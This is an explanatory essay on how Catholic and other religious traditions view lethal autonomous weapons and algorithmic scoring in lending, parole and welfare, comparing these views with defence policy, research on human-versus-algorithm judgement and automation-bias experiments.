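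In one episode of the epic, the warrior Ashwatthama releases a divine weapon of enormous power after the battle, and Arjuna releases another to counter it. Two sages step between them and ask both men to withdraw their weapons. Arjuna has the self-discipline to recall his, but Ashwatthama does not, and he turns his against the unborn children of his enemies. The epic condemns him severely. A Hindu opponent of autonomous weapons could conclude that nobody should release a weapon they cannot recall. But Arjuna also used such a weapon, apparently with the sages' understanding, so the story supports demanding control over such weapons more than refusing to possess them.

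Sikh teaching permits force as a last resort. A letter attributed to Guru Gobind Singh, the tenth Sikh guru, says it is right to draw the sword when all other means have failed. The ideal fighter is a "saint-soldier" who protects the weak and controls his own anger. This makes combat a test of character, which could not apply to a machine. The Akal Takht in Amritsar, which can issue edicts to Sikhs, does not appear to have issued one on autonomous weapons.

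The Bahá'í faith is unusual among these traditions in being led by a single elected body, the Universal House of Justice in Haifa. It could rule on these weapons for all Bahá'ís but does not seem to have done so. The Bahá'í International Community, which represents the faith at the United Nations, has published a statement on digital technology and social justice. Bahá'u'lláh, the founder, taught that states should reduce their armaments to what they need for internal order and act together against any aggressor. An arms race in autonomous weapons would have no purpose under such an arrangement, but his teaching gives little guidance on what an army should do before it exists.

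### The Hiroshima signing of July 2024

Jewish and Muslim representatives signed the Rome Call, the Pontifical Academy for Life's general statement on AI ethics, in Rome in January 2023. Buddhist, Hindu, Zoroastrian and Bahá'í representatives and leaders of Japanese religions joined them at a meeting in Hiroshima on 9 and 10 July 2024 and signed the document in the park that commemorates the atomic bombing. The Academy organised the meeting with Religions for Peace Japan, the Abu Dhabi Forum for Peace and the interfaith commission of Israel's Chief Rabbinate.

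Pope Francis sent a message repeating the appeal about lethal autonomous weapons that he had made at the G7 a month earlier. The choice of city gave his words considerable force. But the participants signed the Rome Call, not his message, and the Rome Call sets out principles for AI in general rather than for weapons. A rabbi or Hindu leader who signed that day could still think, as Michael Abraham does, that a ban on autonomous weapons would be naive.

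## What do religious leaders say about algorithms that rank, score and select people?

The Rome Call for AI Ethics, the text that religious leaders signed in Hiroshima, deals mainly with civilian software. The Pontifical Academy for Life first signed it on 28 February 2020, together with Microsoft, IBM, the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization and Italy's innovation ministry. The Call's six principles are probably the closest thing to a common religious position on algorithmic scoring. Popes Francis and Leo XIV have since asked for much more than the Call does, so most of the detailed religious teaching on the subject is Catholic.

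### The six principles of the Rome Call

The first signatories accepted the wording in the Vatican's *Rome Call for AI Ethics* (2020). The initiative's website now has a shorter version, *The call*, which differs in places.

| Principle | Text of 2020 | Current short version |
|---|---|---|
| Transparency | AI systems must "in principle" be explainable | Everyone must be able to understand them |
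| Inclusion | Developers must consider everyone's needs, so that all can benefit | Systems must not discriminate against anyone |
| Responsibility, now "accountability" | Those who design and deploy AI must proceed responsibly and transparently | Someone must always take responsibility for what a machine does |
| Impartiality | Nobody should create or act according to bias | Systems must not follow or create biases |
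| Reliability | Systems must work reliably | The same |
| Security and privacy | Systems must work securely and respect users' privacy | The same |

The changes to the first and third principles matter most to someone who was refused a bank loan. Under the 2020 text, the bank could argue that its system is explainable because its engineers could explain the refusal to a regulator. Under the newer version, the applicant must be able to understand the refusal too. The 2020 text also says that companies should behave responsibly in general, but a bank can do that without anyone taking responsibility for this particular refusal.

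The 2020 signatories also proposed "some form of" a "duty of explanation", under which people should be able to learn the logic behind a decision and the system's purpose. A loan applicant might then find out that missed payments counted heavily against her, and that the bank was predicting whether she would default, not whether the loan would help her. RAND's *Catholic Church and Tech Companies Join to Call for Transparency in AI* (2020) gives the example of an algorithm that bars someone from a plane as a security risk without giving a reason. The commentary adds that human dignity, unlike a human right, gives nobody a claim in court, but does imply keeping people involved in consequential decisions.

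Fortune (2020) predicted that critics would call the principles vague, impractical and hard to enforce, as they had with similar charters. The criticism is fair because a signatory that breaks a principle faces no penalty, and "bias" has several technical meanings that can conflict.

The principles also don't require a person to make the decision, a requirement that later Catholic teaching treats as essential. A bank could refuse loans automatically and still comply, as long as it explained the refusals, tested the system for bias and named a manager who took responsibility. Francis (2023) went further when the Jewish and Muslim delegations joined in January 2023, saying in *Address of His Holiness Pope Francis to Participants in the "Rome Call"* that it was unacceptable to entrust a decision about an asylum seeker's life and future to an algorithm. But that was his own speech, and the delegations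 did not sign it.

### Francis on scores and second chances

Two months later Francis addressed the Minerva Dialogues, a Vatican meeting of technologists and theologians. In *Address of His Holiness Pope Francis to Participants in the "Minerva Dialogues"* (Francis, 2023), he asked for caution about delegating social and economic judgements to algorithms that process data on a person's makeup and past behaviour. He said that companies often collect such data surreptitiously and that society's prejudices can contaminate it. His main objection, which would apply even to data collected openly and free of prejudice, was that nobody should use a person's past to deny them the chance to change. He said algorithms must not exclude "compassion, mercy, forgiveness", or the hope that people can change.

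In the same speech he criticised a false idea of merit that ignores people's unequal starting points and treats poverty as the fault of the poor. He did not apply this criticism to scoring, but it fits credit scores. A missed payment affects a borrower's score in much the same way whether she was careless or had just lost her job, so an unlucky borrower can look irresponsible.

Francis (2023) gave concrete examples of these remarks in *Artificial Intelligence and Peace*, his message for the World Day of Peace on 1 January 2024. He wrote that AI systems could in future determine who gets a mortgage, a job, asylum or social assistance, and who is likely to reoffend. Some of this was not new, since Illinois's parole board was using statistical predictions in the 1930s and American lenders have relied on credit scores for decades.

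Francis's argument about error is stronger than his forecast. He wrote that such systems lack the "different levels of mediation" that human decisions pass through, so mistakes multiply. People turned down by a prejudiced loan officer may do better at another branch, but a faulty model gives the same wrong answer at every branch. The mistake can also spread from one part of life to another, which Francis called a domino effect. For example, a man refused a car loan may lose his job because he can't get to work, and then get a worse score because he is unemployed.

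At the G7 summit in June 2024, Francis used software that advises judges as his main civilian example. The full text of his speech is in the Vatican's *Participation of the Holy Father Francis in the G7 at Borgo Egnazia* (2024), though he read only part of it aloud, according to Catholic News Service's *World needs urgent political action to guide AI, pope tells G7* (2024). In his example, a judge is deciding whether a prisoner may serve the rest of a sentence at home, and a program predicts whether the prisoner will commit the same crime again. It bases the prediction on the type of offence, the prisoner's behaviour in prison and a psychological assessment. Francis said the program may also have access to the prisoner's ethnic origin, education and credit rating, and that even an unpaid parking fine from years ago could affect the outcome.

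A system that advises a judge is a decision-support system, because the judge formally decides. Francis warned that such a system sometimes risks "de facto delegating to a machine the last word" about a person's future. He said that its categories may contain prejudice, and that a machine cannot take into account that human beings keep developing and can surprise us.

Francis's account of the data does not fit every tool. COMPAS, a commercial program that some American courts use, does not take race as an input. But it does use information about matters such as arrests in the family, which can differ between racial groups because the police have treated them differently. Removing ethnic origin from the form therefore doesn't settle his first concern. His second is harder for an engineer to address, because no choice of categories can record what a person will do in the future.

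The G7 leaders acknowledged in their final statement that algorithms that predict reoffending could affect the justice system, PBS reported. They did not adopt Francis's view that decisions must always remain with people.

### Which decisions may a machine settle?

Vatican texts differ in how strictly they forbid delegating decisions to algorithms, though their similar wording makes the differences easy to miss. On lending and hiring, the Vatican has only urged caution, so a bank could follow its advice and still automate some decisions. *Antiqua et nova*, the Vatican's note of January 2025, repeats the warning from the Minerva Dialogues word for word and applies it to "social scoring", which means grading people on their behaviour, characteristics or history.

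The note says that people must always make the decisions about a patient's treatment and "never" delegate them to AI. It welcomes software that helps with diagnosis, but rejects using AI to decide who gets treatment based mainly on economic grounds or measures of efficiency. This last rule concerns the system's purpose as well as its independence, so a doctor's signature would not make it acceptable for a hospital to rank patients for a scarce operation by expected cost.

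Francis's G7 example falls between caution and prohibition, because he described a danger but did not propose banning the software. Leo was stricter in his October 2026 address, where he said that only people should make decisions about life and freedom. Parole and home confinement are decisions about freedom, so by his standard a score may not settle them. The same applies to asylum, at least when refusal means detention or a return to danger.

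A mortgage refusal can shape a person's life and freedom, but it is not obviously a decision about either. No Vatican text seems to say whether a bank may automatically refuse a small loan if the applicant can easily have a person review the decision. A ban on all automated refusals would be hard to defend, since it would cover a card payment declined for lack of funds. Caution is probably the right standard for small, reversible decisions, but a stricter one should apply when a family's only realistic chance of a home is at stake.

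The Vatican does not regard all scoring as harmful. *Antiqua et nova* says that AI could help organisations identify people in need and counter discrimination. For example, a city could use a model to find pensioners who qualify for heating support but have never applied. If that model is wrong about someone, an official makes an unnecessary phone call, whereas a similar mistake by a model that stops payments can leave a family without food.

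### The argument in *Magnifica Humanitas*

Leo discusses these systems mainly in paragraphs 102 to 105 of his May 2026 encyclical, with related remarks in paragraphs 71, 80 and 171. In paragraph 102 he takes up Francis's words about compassion, mercy and forgiveness. Francis first gave this warning to a small audience in 2023, little more than three years before the encyclical.

Leo argues that choosing what an algorithm measures is a moral choice as well as a technical one. He says the result then looks neutral because it comes from a calculation, and nobody answers for it because everyone involved can attribute it to the system. The people it excludes have no way to object.

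A Dutch scandal over childcare benefits shows how each of these steps can lead to the next. From 2013 the Dutch tax authority used a risk model to choose which claims its staff should check for fraud. Somebody had decided that nationality was a sign of risk, so the model factored in whether the claimant had Dutch nationality. Officials saw a high score but, as Amnesty International reported in *Xenophobic Machines* (2021), were not told the reasons for it. The authority demanded that thousands of families repay large sums, often over small errors in their paperwork. Many parents could not find out what they had done wrong, so they had nothing specific to contest. For years the families found hardly anyone who would take responsibility. The government resigned over the affair in January 2021.

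Secular researchers agree with Leo about the first step. *The Overstated Cost of AI Fairness in Criminal Justice* (2026) treats the decision to predict at all, the outcome to predict and the measure of accuracy as "normative exercises", or judgements about what ought to count. Designers of parole tools, for example, want to predict crime, but the records mostly show arrests. If the police patrol one district more heavily than another, two people who behave identically but live in different districts will have different chances of a new arrest, and a model trained on arrests will give them different scores.

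Human rules also reflect choices, however. A bank manager in 1960 who required a steady job and a local address had also decided what counted. Software mostly adds scale, and a number whose origin the person using it often doesn't know. The second, third and fourth steps are also avoidable, since an agency can publish its formula, name the official who chose the cut-off and give people a hearing. Leo's argument is therefore best read as an objection to a common way of using scores, not as proof that every score is unjust.

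#### Who answers for a score

Leo's rule for weapons, that responsibility must be clear at every stage, also covers civilian systems. The Vatican's *Antiqua et nova* had already explained that learning systems make this difficult, because engineers may be unable to reconstruct how a system reached its result and harm may appear only years later. It concluded that the people who make decisions with AI must bear ultimate responsibility, and that there must also be accountability at each earlier stage. Anyone who follows a system's results remains responsible for the power they have delegated to it.

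For the woman whose loan application failed, this means several people are responsible for different things. The developer is responsible for selling a model with a flaw he knew about. The manager who set the cut-off is responsible for excluding her and everyone like her, most of whom would repay. The loan officer is responsible for turning her down on the evidence in her case. It is therefore false to tell her that the computer refused her, because the bank made that decision.

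The Vatican demands less here than it does for weapons, for which an identifiable person must answer. For civilian AI, Antiqua et Nova (2025) also calls for regulation that keeps "all legal entities" accountable, including companies. Corporate liability helps a rejected loan applicant, since a bank can pay more compensation than a loan officer can. But a bank may also treat an occasional fine as a cost of doing business, and then nobody has had to consider whether the refusal was wrong.

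#### Feeds

Leo extends his concern to news feeds and similar systems, which affect people indirectly by ranking content. He argues that whoever decides what a platform amplifies or hides also influences public opinion. For example, if a user reads only the first 30 of 500 new posts, the platform can keep her from seeing a report on pollution in her town by ranking it 200th, without deleting it.

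Francis had made a similar point in his peace message, where he wrote that platforms select information by criteria users do not always perceive. He wanted producers, deployers and public authorities to bear clear legal responsibility for systems that steer people's choices. *Antiqua et nova* also warns that a few companies control the main applications and could use them to manipulate consciences and elections.

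Social media feeds do not fit the Catholic demand that a person make each decision, because employees set only the general aim. People have to take responsibility for that aim, for example for choosing between keeping users on the site and showing them what they asked to follow. No ordering is neutral, and even a feed in date order favours whoever posts most often.

The evidence that ranking changes opinions is mixed. Andrew Guess and colleagues (2023) switched a sample of Facebook and Instagram users to feeds in date order for three months around the 2020 US election. The users saw noticeably different posts, but their political attitudes hardly changed. Tiziano Piccardi and colleagues (2025) moved hostile partisan posts up or down in people's feeds on X and found small changes in how warmly users felt towards the opposing party. Neither experiment tested what happens over many years, or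 when a subject disappears from view for a whole society. Leo's claim is plausible on that scale but much harder to prove.

### One thousand parole applicants

This example and its numbers are invented. A parole board has 1,000 applicants, of whom 200 would commit another crime if released. A tool flags 300 applicants as high risk, and 140 of those would reoffend.

| | Would reoffend | Would not reoffend | Total |
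|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 140 | 160 | 300 |
| Not flagged | 60 | 640 | 700 |
| Total | 200 | 800 | 1,000 |

The tool is useful. Flagged applicants have a 47% chance of reoffending (140 of 300), compared with about 9% for unflagged applicants (60 of 700), and the tool flags 70% of those who would reoffend. But most flagged applicants (160 of 300) would not reoffend. If the board keeps everyone with a flag in prison, it holds one in five of the applicants who would not reoffend.

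A seller could truthfully say that the tool is correct for 78% of the applicants, since it correctly sorts 140 who would reoffend and 640 who would not. Yet a tool that flagged nobody would be correct for 80%. Accuracy is a poor measure here because it counts a needless year in prison and a new assault as equal errors. Somebody has to decide how many needless years in prison are worth preventing one assault, and Leo says a calculation can conceal that kind of choice.

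The 160 cannot prove that the tool was wrong about them, because they are still in prison and have no chance to show that they would not commit crimes if released. The board does see the crimes of the 60 it released by mistake, and newspapers may report them. A board that learns only from the mistakes it can see will tend to become stricter over time.

Three safeguards follow from the Catholic texts, and each would change the outcome differently. The table applies them one at a time, again with invented numbers.

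| Arrangement | Held, but would not reoffend | Released, and reoffend |
|---|---|---|
| Every flag means refusal | 160 | 60 |
| A named member signs every refusal without studying it | 160 | 60 |
| A named member studies the flagged files and releases 50 people, of whom 10 reoffend | 120 | 70 |
| Appeals free 30 flagged people, of whom 4 reoffend | 134 | 64 |
| The board hears evidence of change and releases 90 flagged people, of whom 20 reoffend | 90 | 80 |

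#### A named decider

Putting a board member's name on each refusal doesn't change the numbers if she merely signs, but it lets a prisoner demand that she explain why he is still in prison. "The tool flagged you" is not an adequate answer, because she knows that the flag is wrong more often than right. Whether she studies the file depends on the conditions for effective control, which are time, information and freedom to disagree. In the example, her work frees 40 people who would have been harmless and 10 who would not, and she is answerable for both groups.

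#### A right of appeal

Appeals work best against errors of fact. A prisoner who finds his brother's conviction listed as his own can have the file corrected. Appeals are less useful to a man whose record is accurate and whose 47% is a sound estimate, because he has no mistake to point to. They also favour people who can read the form, afford help and believe that someone will listen, so many of the 160 would never file one.

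#### Evidence of change

Francis's argument about mercy applies most directly to this safeguard. Many tools rely heavily on facts that a prisoner can no longer change, such as his age at his first arrest. If the board also considers what he has done since, it may find 90 flagged applicants who have finished addiction treatment and have a job waiting. Only 20 of them would reoffend, a risk of 22%, which is close to the average for all applicants.

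An engineer would reply that the tool should be improved. If treatment and a job offer predict who will stay out of trouble, the model can include them, and it would then flag different people. That is correct, and a religious critic should welcome the improvement. But some evidence of change goes unrecorded, such as a letter to a victim or the way a man speaks about what he did. Francis's claim also goes beyond prediction, because in his view society owes people hope even when the odds are against them.

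Judaism and Islam have similar ideas. The Mishnah, the early code of rabbinic law, forbids reminding a penitent of his former deeds. The Talmud disqualifies professional dice players as witnesses until they have broken their dice and would not play even for nothing, so they must show change through conduct and not just express regret. The Qur'an tells believers to avoid much suspicion and not to spy on each other (49:12), and a saying of the Prophet compares someone who repents of a sin to someone who never committed it. No major Jewish or Muslim authority seems to have applied these texts to risk scores in a formal ruling. A court may also need to consider a past offence to protect people, even if a neighbour should not mention it.

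In the example, showing mercy by releasing the 90 frees 70 people who would otherwise have stayed in prison needlessly, but the other 20 commit new crimes against people who had no say in the decision. The papal texts on scoring say little about those victims.

### Are human judges any better?

The most serious objection to the religious case is that human judges also make mistakes and have prejudices. *Do Judges Behave Like Algorithms?* (2026) argues that a fixed formula gives identical cases the same score, whereas two judges, or one judge on two different days, may treat them differently. Anyone can inspect a simple published formula, which is impossible with a judge's reasoning, and researchers can test a formula for bias more easily. The paper cites a 2015 study by Sacks, Sainato and Ackerman, who found that Black and Hispanic defendants in the United States were more likely than white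 defendants to have to pay for bail and less likely to get out.

The paper also answers part of Francis's complaint that even programmers struggle to understand complex algorithms. It argues that most risk tools in criminal justice are transparent and that courts should use only transparent ones. Many are little more than a sheet on which an official adds up points for age and earlier convictions. Such a tool satisfies the Rome Call's first principle, transparency, better than most judges could.

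Evidence on accuracy is less one-sided. *Man and machine* (2026), a review of the research, finds that people's predictions sometimes match those of algorithms and sometimes fall short, in both accuracy and fairness. Dressel and Farid (2018) gave online volunteers short descriptions of defendants. The volunteers' pooled answers were right roughly two-thirds of the time, about as often as COMPAS. But the volunteers learned after each case whether they had been right. People did considerably worse in studies without that immediate feedback, which real judges rarely get. These experiments are also an unfair test of judges in one respect, because the participants saw only tidy, relevant facts and never met the defendant.

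According to the review, studies of real courts show that stricter judges do not concentrate on the most dangerous defendants or apply a consistent threshold of risk. They have particular trouble with high-risk cases and give too much weight to whatever stands out. In one of the studies, Kleinberg and colleagues (2018) estimated from New York bail records that an algorithm could reduce the number of people in jail before trial by up to 42% with no increase in crime.

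That estimate should trouble anyone who opposes these tools in the name of mercy. If it is even half right, refusing to use an algorithm keeps thousands of people in jail who could safely go home. The estimate depends on judges following the algorithm's recommendations and on assumptions about how the jailed defendants would have behaved if released, which nobody observed. But another study in the review compared judges working alone with the recommendations of the Public Safety Assessment, a bail tool used by many American courts, and found that the tool made more errors. It also wrongly labelled more people as likely to reoffend, which made its cash bail recommendations needlessly harsh.

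Judges in Virginia at first changed their sentences in response to risk scores but later relied on the scores less, according to a study by Stevenson and Doleac described in *The Overstated Cost of AI Fairness in Criminal Justice*. The judges also took account of a defendant's age, gender and race. The researchers warned that making the scores less biased "will not necessarily reduce bias in use".

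Stevenson and Doleac also found that the judges often showed leniency to young defendants, even though young people are more likely to reoffend. This leniency is an error if judges are assessed only on prediction, but courts have long regarded the young as less to blame. The judges may have known the risk and decided that it should not determine the sentence, which Francis would presumably count as mercy. Some of what looks like poor judgement in these comparisons is therefore disagreement with the tool's purpose.

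A religious defender of human judgement can concede most of the evidence about accuracy and still object that a formula cannot answer for its decisions. A published formula is easier to understand than a judge, but it cannot regret a decision, owe anyone an apology or accept the consequences, which the Vatican considers part of being a moral agent. A judge who cannot fully explain her reasoning must still justify the sentence, and a higher court can overturn it. This argument shows that a person must answer for each decision, but not that she must make the prediction herself, since a board can adopt a good formula, use it openly and answer for the results.

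The papal texts do not address a weakness in the appeal to mercy, which is that judges show it unevenly. A judge who sees his own son in a white defendant and a stranger in a Black one may be sincerely merciful to the first, but the result is still unjust. In the Gospel parable of the workers in the vineyard, the owner pays those who came last as much as those who worked all day, and asks whether anyone should resent his generosity. But he is giving away his own money. A judge exercises power on the public's behalf, so a defendant may reasonably ask why someone else received mercy and he did not.

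Courts could use the tools to check for this. If judges release 70% of white applicants with a given score but only 50% of Black applicants with the same score, they need to explain the difference. The score may itself be biased, so the comparison would justify an inquiry but could not settle it. Nothing in the Catholic texts forbids such a check, because judges would still make the decisions and the software would review them.

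## What counts as human control?

A judge or an officer who formally makes a decision may in practice leave it to the software. Religious texts on AI therefore tend to call for more than a human signature, but they seldom define what else is required. The weapons debate has three main formulas. Leo's encyclical calls for "effective, self-aware and responsible human control", Stop Killer Robots for "meaningful human control", and the US Defense Department for "appropriate levels of human judgment".

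The campaign's phrase, "meaningful human control," comes from Article 36, a British disarmament group that in 2013 called for such control over every individual attack. Richard Moyes, one of the group's founders, later listed its requirements as predictable technology, accurate information about the weapon and the place where it will operate, a chance to intervene in time, and someone accountable for the result. States have never agreed on a definition.

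| | Encyclical | Campaign | US Defense Department |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge | Why the system proposes this target, and that a life depends on the answer | How the weapon works, what it will attack and what else is nearby | How to operate the weapon; specialists must be able to explain and audit the technology |
| Time | Enough for moral judgement | Enough to judge and intervene | No minimum for the operator |
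| Power to stop | The person's decision settles whether to use force | Intervention while it can still make a difference | Clear procedures for switching functions off |
| What the person judges | This use of lethal force | Each attack, which may include several targets | Possibly only whether to deploy the weapon |

Most of the disagreement is over the last row. Suppose a commander sends a munition to search a valley for six hours and attack any armoured vehicle of a certain type. She can satisfy the American formula by thinking carefully about the valley, the hours and the vehicles before she launches. Under the campaign's formula, it matters whether she can know what will be in the valley during those six hours. She fails the encyclical's test either way, because nobody decides to attack the particular vehicle or the people inside it.

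American diplomats prefer the term "judgment" to "control". In a 2018 paper for the CCW, they argued that an operator might control every function of a weapon and still approve its suggestions by reflex, with hardly any judgment. They are right, and religious critics of targeting software make much the same complaint. But their argument supports requiring judgment as well as control. It doesn't show that judgment at the time of launch is enough.

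### The American directive and the 2026 rewrite

The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (Directive 3000.09, 2023) sets much more specific requirements for the machine itself than any religious text does. The armed forces must test a weapon in realistic conditions, against an enemy who adapts to it. The weapon must complete its attack within the area and time the commander intended, or else break off or request an operator's input. Its controls must make clear which actions the operator performs and which the system does. Three senior officials must approve most autonomous weapons before formal development and again before the forces field them, with exceptions such as operator-supervised defences that fire at incoming objects. The churches can learn from these requirements, because an officer could be as conscientious as Leo wishes and still lose control of a badly tested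 weapon.

The directive has two large gaps. It does not define "appropriate", and Human Rights Watch (2023) criticised the department for keeping such ambiguities when it revised the 2012 version. The directive also excludes systems that are not weapons, so it would seem not to cover a program that only suggests targets to an analyst, although the department's general principles for AI still apply.

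Even American officials misread the policy. In 2021 an army colonel who worked on defences against drones said that a human had to be "within the decision cycle" to authorise an attack. *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread*, a commentary from the Washington think tank CSIS, calls him "simply wrong". In June 2026 a Defense Department official cited the directive to NOTUS, in *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate*, as evidence that a human operator "has always been in the loop", but the directive's 2023 text does not require this.

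On 5 June 2026, President Trump ordered an update of the directive. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum 11* gave the defense secretary 90 days, until 3 September, to complete it and required a review every year after that. The sentence ordering the update calls for AI systems that respect the chain of command but does not mention human judgement. Senator Ruben Gallego, quoted in DefenseScoop's *Senator questions Pentagon’s plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026), feared that a hasty revision would weaken the rules that confine weapons to an area, let people stop them and protect them from enemy interference. The department does not appear to have published a new version by early December, so the January 2023 wording seems to be the latest.

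Congress may write part of the wording into law. A draft defence bill that the Senate Armed Services Committee finished on 10 June would require "appropriate levels of human judgment" and systems that let commanders exercise "ultimate human responsibility over the use of force", according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*. The second requirement is closer to Leo's chain of responsibility, but a commander could take ultimate responsibility for a weapon without approving any of its targets. An earlier provision, summarised in AGORA's *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026, Section 1061*, already requires the department to notify Congress within 30 days of waiving the directive's requirements for a weapon.

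### Approval, veto and limits set in advance

People can control a weapon by approving each strike, by watching it and stopping it when necessary, or by limiting beforehand what it can do.

A weapon that needs human approval does not attack if the operator is asleep, distracted or unsure. The operator can also look at the individual target and notice, for instance, that the men beside a launcher are trying to surrender. But approval causes delay and requires a radio link, which an enemy can jam.

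A veto reverses the default, so the weapon attacks if the operator does nothing. American policy classes such weapons as autonomous, according to the definition in DefenseScoop's *Pentagon updates guidance for development, fielding and employment of autonomous weapon systems* (2023), which includes weapons that an operator can override. A veto depends on the operator's attention, and people are poor at watching for rare events. In experiments that the psychologist Norman Mackworth published in 1948, volunteers watched a clock hand for occasional double jumps and missed noticeably more of them after the first half-hour. An operator supervising 20 drones may also see two of them begin to attack at once.

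The third approach puts all the human decisions before the launch, in the target profile, the testing and the limits on area and time. Such limits can be very effective. A ship's gun that fires only at small objects approaching at the speed of a missile is unlikely to hit a fishing boat. *The Governance Of AI-Driven Systems For The Military* (Zampaglione, Fukai Sanchez and Castro, 2026) discusses design constraints and oversight throughout a system's life, alongside meaningful human control, as ways to reduce the risks. In a town, though, limits set in the morning cannot take account of changes later in the day, such as children leaving school in the afternoon.

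The religious texts rarely use these categories, so the following table involves some interpretation.

| Text | Approval of each strike | Supervision with a veto | Limits set in advance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Encyclical, 2026 | Acceptable, if the person has time and can examine the evidence | Probably unacceptable for lethal force | Unacceptable for lethal force |
| Interfaith statement, 2023 | Acceptable | Unacceptable if the weapon targets people | Acceptable against objects, if the limits are tight |
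| Nevins's responsum, 2019 | Acceptable | Acceptable only against objects such as missiles | Acceptable only against objects such as missiles |
| Evangelical principles, 2019 | Acceptable | Acceptable | Perhaps acceptable, if someone reviews the attack |
| Joint statement on AI in warfare, 2026 | Unacceptable if AI suggested the target | Unacceptable | Unacceptable |

The encyclical's position on vetoes is the hardest to determine. A Catholic officer could argue that a supervisor who sees an attack coming, thinks about it and lets it proceed has decided to use force. That is plausible if she watches one weapon and has several minutes' warning, but much less so if she has four seconds or was looking at another screen, because then the attack goes ahead without anyone deciding that it should. The Vatican's 2025 definition also weakens the officer's argument, since it covers any weapon capable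 of striking without direct human intervention. Missile defence is an easier case for Catholics than that definition suggests, because Leo's rule concerns lethal force and shooting down an unmanned missile normally kills nobody.

### Control without a button

In 2018, Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven, philosophers at Delft University of Technology, proposed an account of meaningful human control that does not depend on anyone approving or vetoing a strike. They adapted John Fischer and Mark Ravizza's theory of moral responsibility, which holds that a person controls an action if the process that leads to it responds to reasons and is the person's own. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven extended this idea to systems of people and machines, and set two conditions.

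The first condition, which they called "tracking", is that the system must respond to the relevant moral reasons of the people who design and use it, and to the relevant facts around it. One way to test this is to change a fact that matters and see whether the system's behaviour changes too. Suppose a commander wants to destroy rocket launchers but not to kill anyone who surrenders. If a launcher's crew walk out with their hands up, she no longer has a reason to attack them. A munition that recognises only the launcher's shape will attack anyway, so it fails the condition even though she chose the time and place.

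The second condition is "tracing". At least one person involved in designing or using the system must both understand its capabilities and possible effects and recognize that others may rightly hold them responsible for those effects. An army can easily fail this condition, because the engineer may know about the classifier's faults but regard its use as somebody else's business, while the commander accepts responsibility but doesn't know about the faults.

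On this account, having a person in the loop is neither necessary nor sufficient for human control. An officer who approves targets she cannot assess does not make the system respond to her reasons. Leo would agree that her approval is not enough, and his demand for "self-aware" control resembles the requirement that someone understand their own responsibility. But the philosophers' account implies that a weapon could attack without any approval and still be under human control, if it responded to the right reasons and someone could properly answer for it. Leo's rule forbids such an attack, however well the weapon performs.

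For now, the two views would probably reject many of the same weapons in towns and villages, where a weapon would have to recognise surrender, injury and civilians, and weigh them as a conscientious commander would. If engineers managed to build a weapon that could do this, the philosophers' conditions might permit it, but the encyclical would not.

The tracking condition also does not specify whose reasons count. Dichter and Yaalon, the Israeli officials who disagreed about bombing the Hamas leaders in 2003, both had serious moral reasons, and no system could have followed both sets of reasons. An engineer can't test whether a weapon follows the right person's judgement until somebody has decided whose judgement that is.

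### How an approver can lose control

Simple arithmetic shows how little a nominal approver may contribute. Suppose software makes *N* recommendations and a share *p* of them are correct. The number of wrong recommendations is then *N*(1 − *p*). If a reviewer catches a share *c* of the wrong ones, the number she wrongly approves is

*N*(1 − *p*)(1 − *c*).

If a system recommends 100 targets with 90% accuracy, ten are wrong. A reviewer who catches half of the errors (*c* = 0.5) approves five wrong targets. A reviewer who catches a tenth of them (*c* = 0.1) approves nine, one fewer than if nobody had looked. Both reviewers sign their names and have the same formal power to refuse.

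| Recommendations | Accuracy | Share of errors caught | Wrongful approvals |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 90% | 0.5 | 5 |
| 100 | 90% | 0.1 | 9 |
| 100 | 95% | 0.1 | 4.5 |
| 1,000 | 95% | 0.1 | 45 |

In the third row, better software with a careless reviewer produces slightly fewer wrongful approvals than worse software with a careful one, a result that an advocate of automation could cite. But armies often buy such software to find more targets, and in the fourth row the larger volume outweighs the gain in accuracy. A larger volume also leaves the reviewer less time for each recommendation, so *c* will probably fall as *N* rises.

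The formula counts only mistaken identity, so it leaves out strikes that hit the right person but kill too many civilians. It also ignores correct recommendations that a cautious reviewer rejects, which matter to an army under fire.

A reviewer needs evidence that can contradict the recommendation. *We Shot the Wrong People* (Ramos, 2026) describes a firefight in Afghanistan in August 2009, when Ramos led a platoon of US Army Rangers. Radio intercepts indicated that the enemy was closing in, his snipers reported movement, and his machine-gun team confirmed it. He authorised them to fire, but they fired at the wrong place, and two Rangers were wounded. No machine made that decision, and he immediately told his commander that he was responsible. He had control in almost every sense discussed here and was still wrong, because all his information supported the same conclusion. Ramos thinks that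 software that flags contradictions might have helped him, though he opposes letting it make the decision.

#### Experiments on over-reliance

Psychologists have measured how often people accept bad advice from machines. Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick (1999) gave students a simulated flying task. All the students had on-screen gauges that they knew to be accurate, and some also had an automated aid that told them when to respond to events. When the aid failed to mention an event, the students who had it responded correctly 59% of the time, compared with 97% for students without it. When the aid recommended something that the gauges contradicted, students followed it in about 65% of cases, so *c* in the formula was about 0.35.

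Professionals also make this mistake. Thomas Dratsch and colleagues (2023) asked 27 radiologists to grade mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. When the suggestion was correct, radiologists at every level of experience gave the right grade about 80% of the time. When it was wrong, the least experienced were right 20% of the time and the most experienced 46%. In the first example, military reviewers would wrongly approve about eight targets if they did as well as the least experienced radiologists, and five or six if they did as well as the most experienced. The comparison is loose, since grading a mammogram is a finer judgement than accepting or rejecting a target, but the radiologists did not face the pressure of combat.

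People can trust machines too little as well as too much. Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn (2024) asked 9,000 adults in nine countries to identify aircraft as friendly or hostile, with advice from a human analyst or an AI system. Those with the least experience of AI were somewhat averse to its advice. People who knew a little were the most inclined to over-rely on it, and the effect levelled off among those who knew more. An army could therefore increase over-reliance by giving officers a short introductory course that made them confident in a system without teaching them how it fails.

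Holding people responsible can reduce automation errors, which gives the religious demand for a named decider some experimental support. In a second study, published in 2000, Skitka, Mosier and Burdick found that participants made fewer of these errors when they had to justify their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions. Having to justify their speed did not have this benefit. An officer whose superiors ask mainly how many targets she has cleared is in the same position as the participants who had to justify their speed, even if the log names her as responsible.

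Similar problems have killed people in war. In March 2003, an American Patriot battery near the Iraqi border classified a returning British Tornado as an incoming missile. According to the British inquiry, the Patriot crew had about a minute to decide whether to engage. They fired, killing both airmen in the Tornado.

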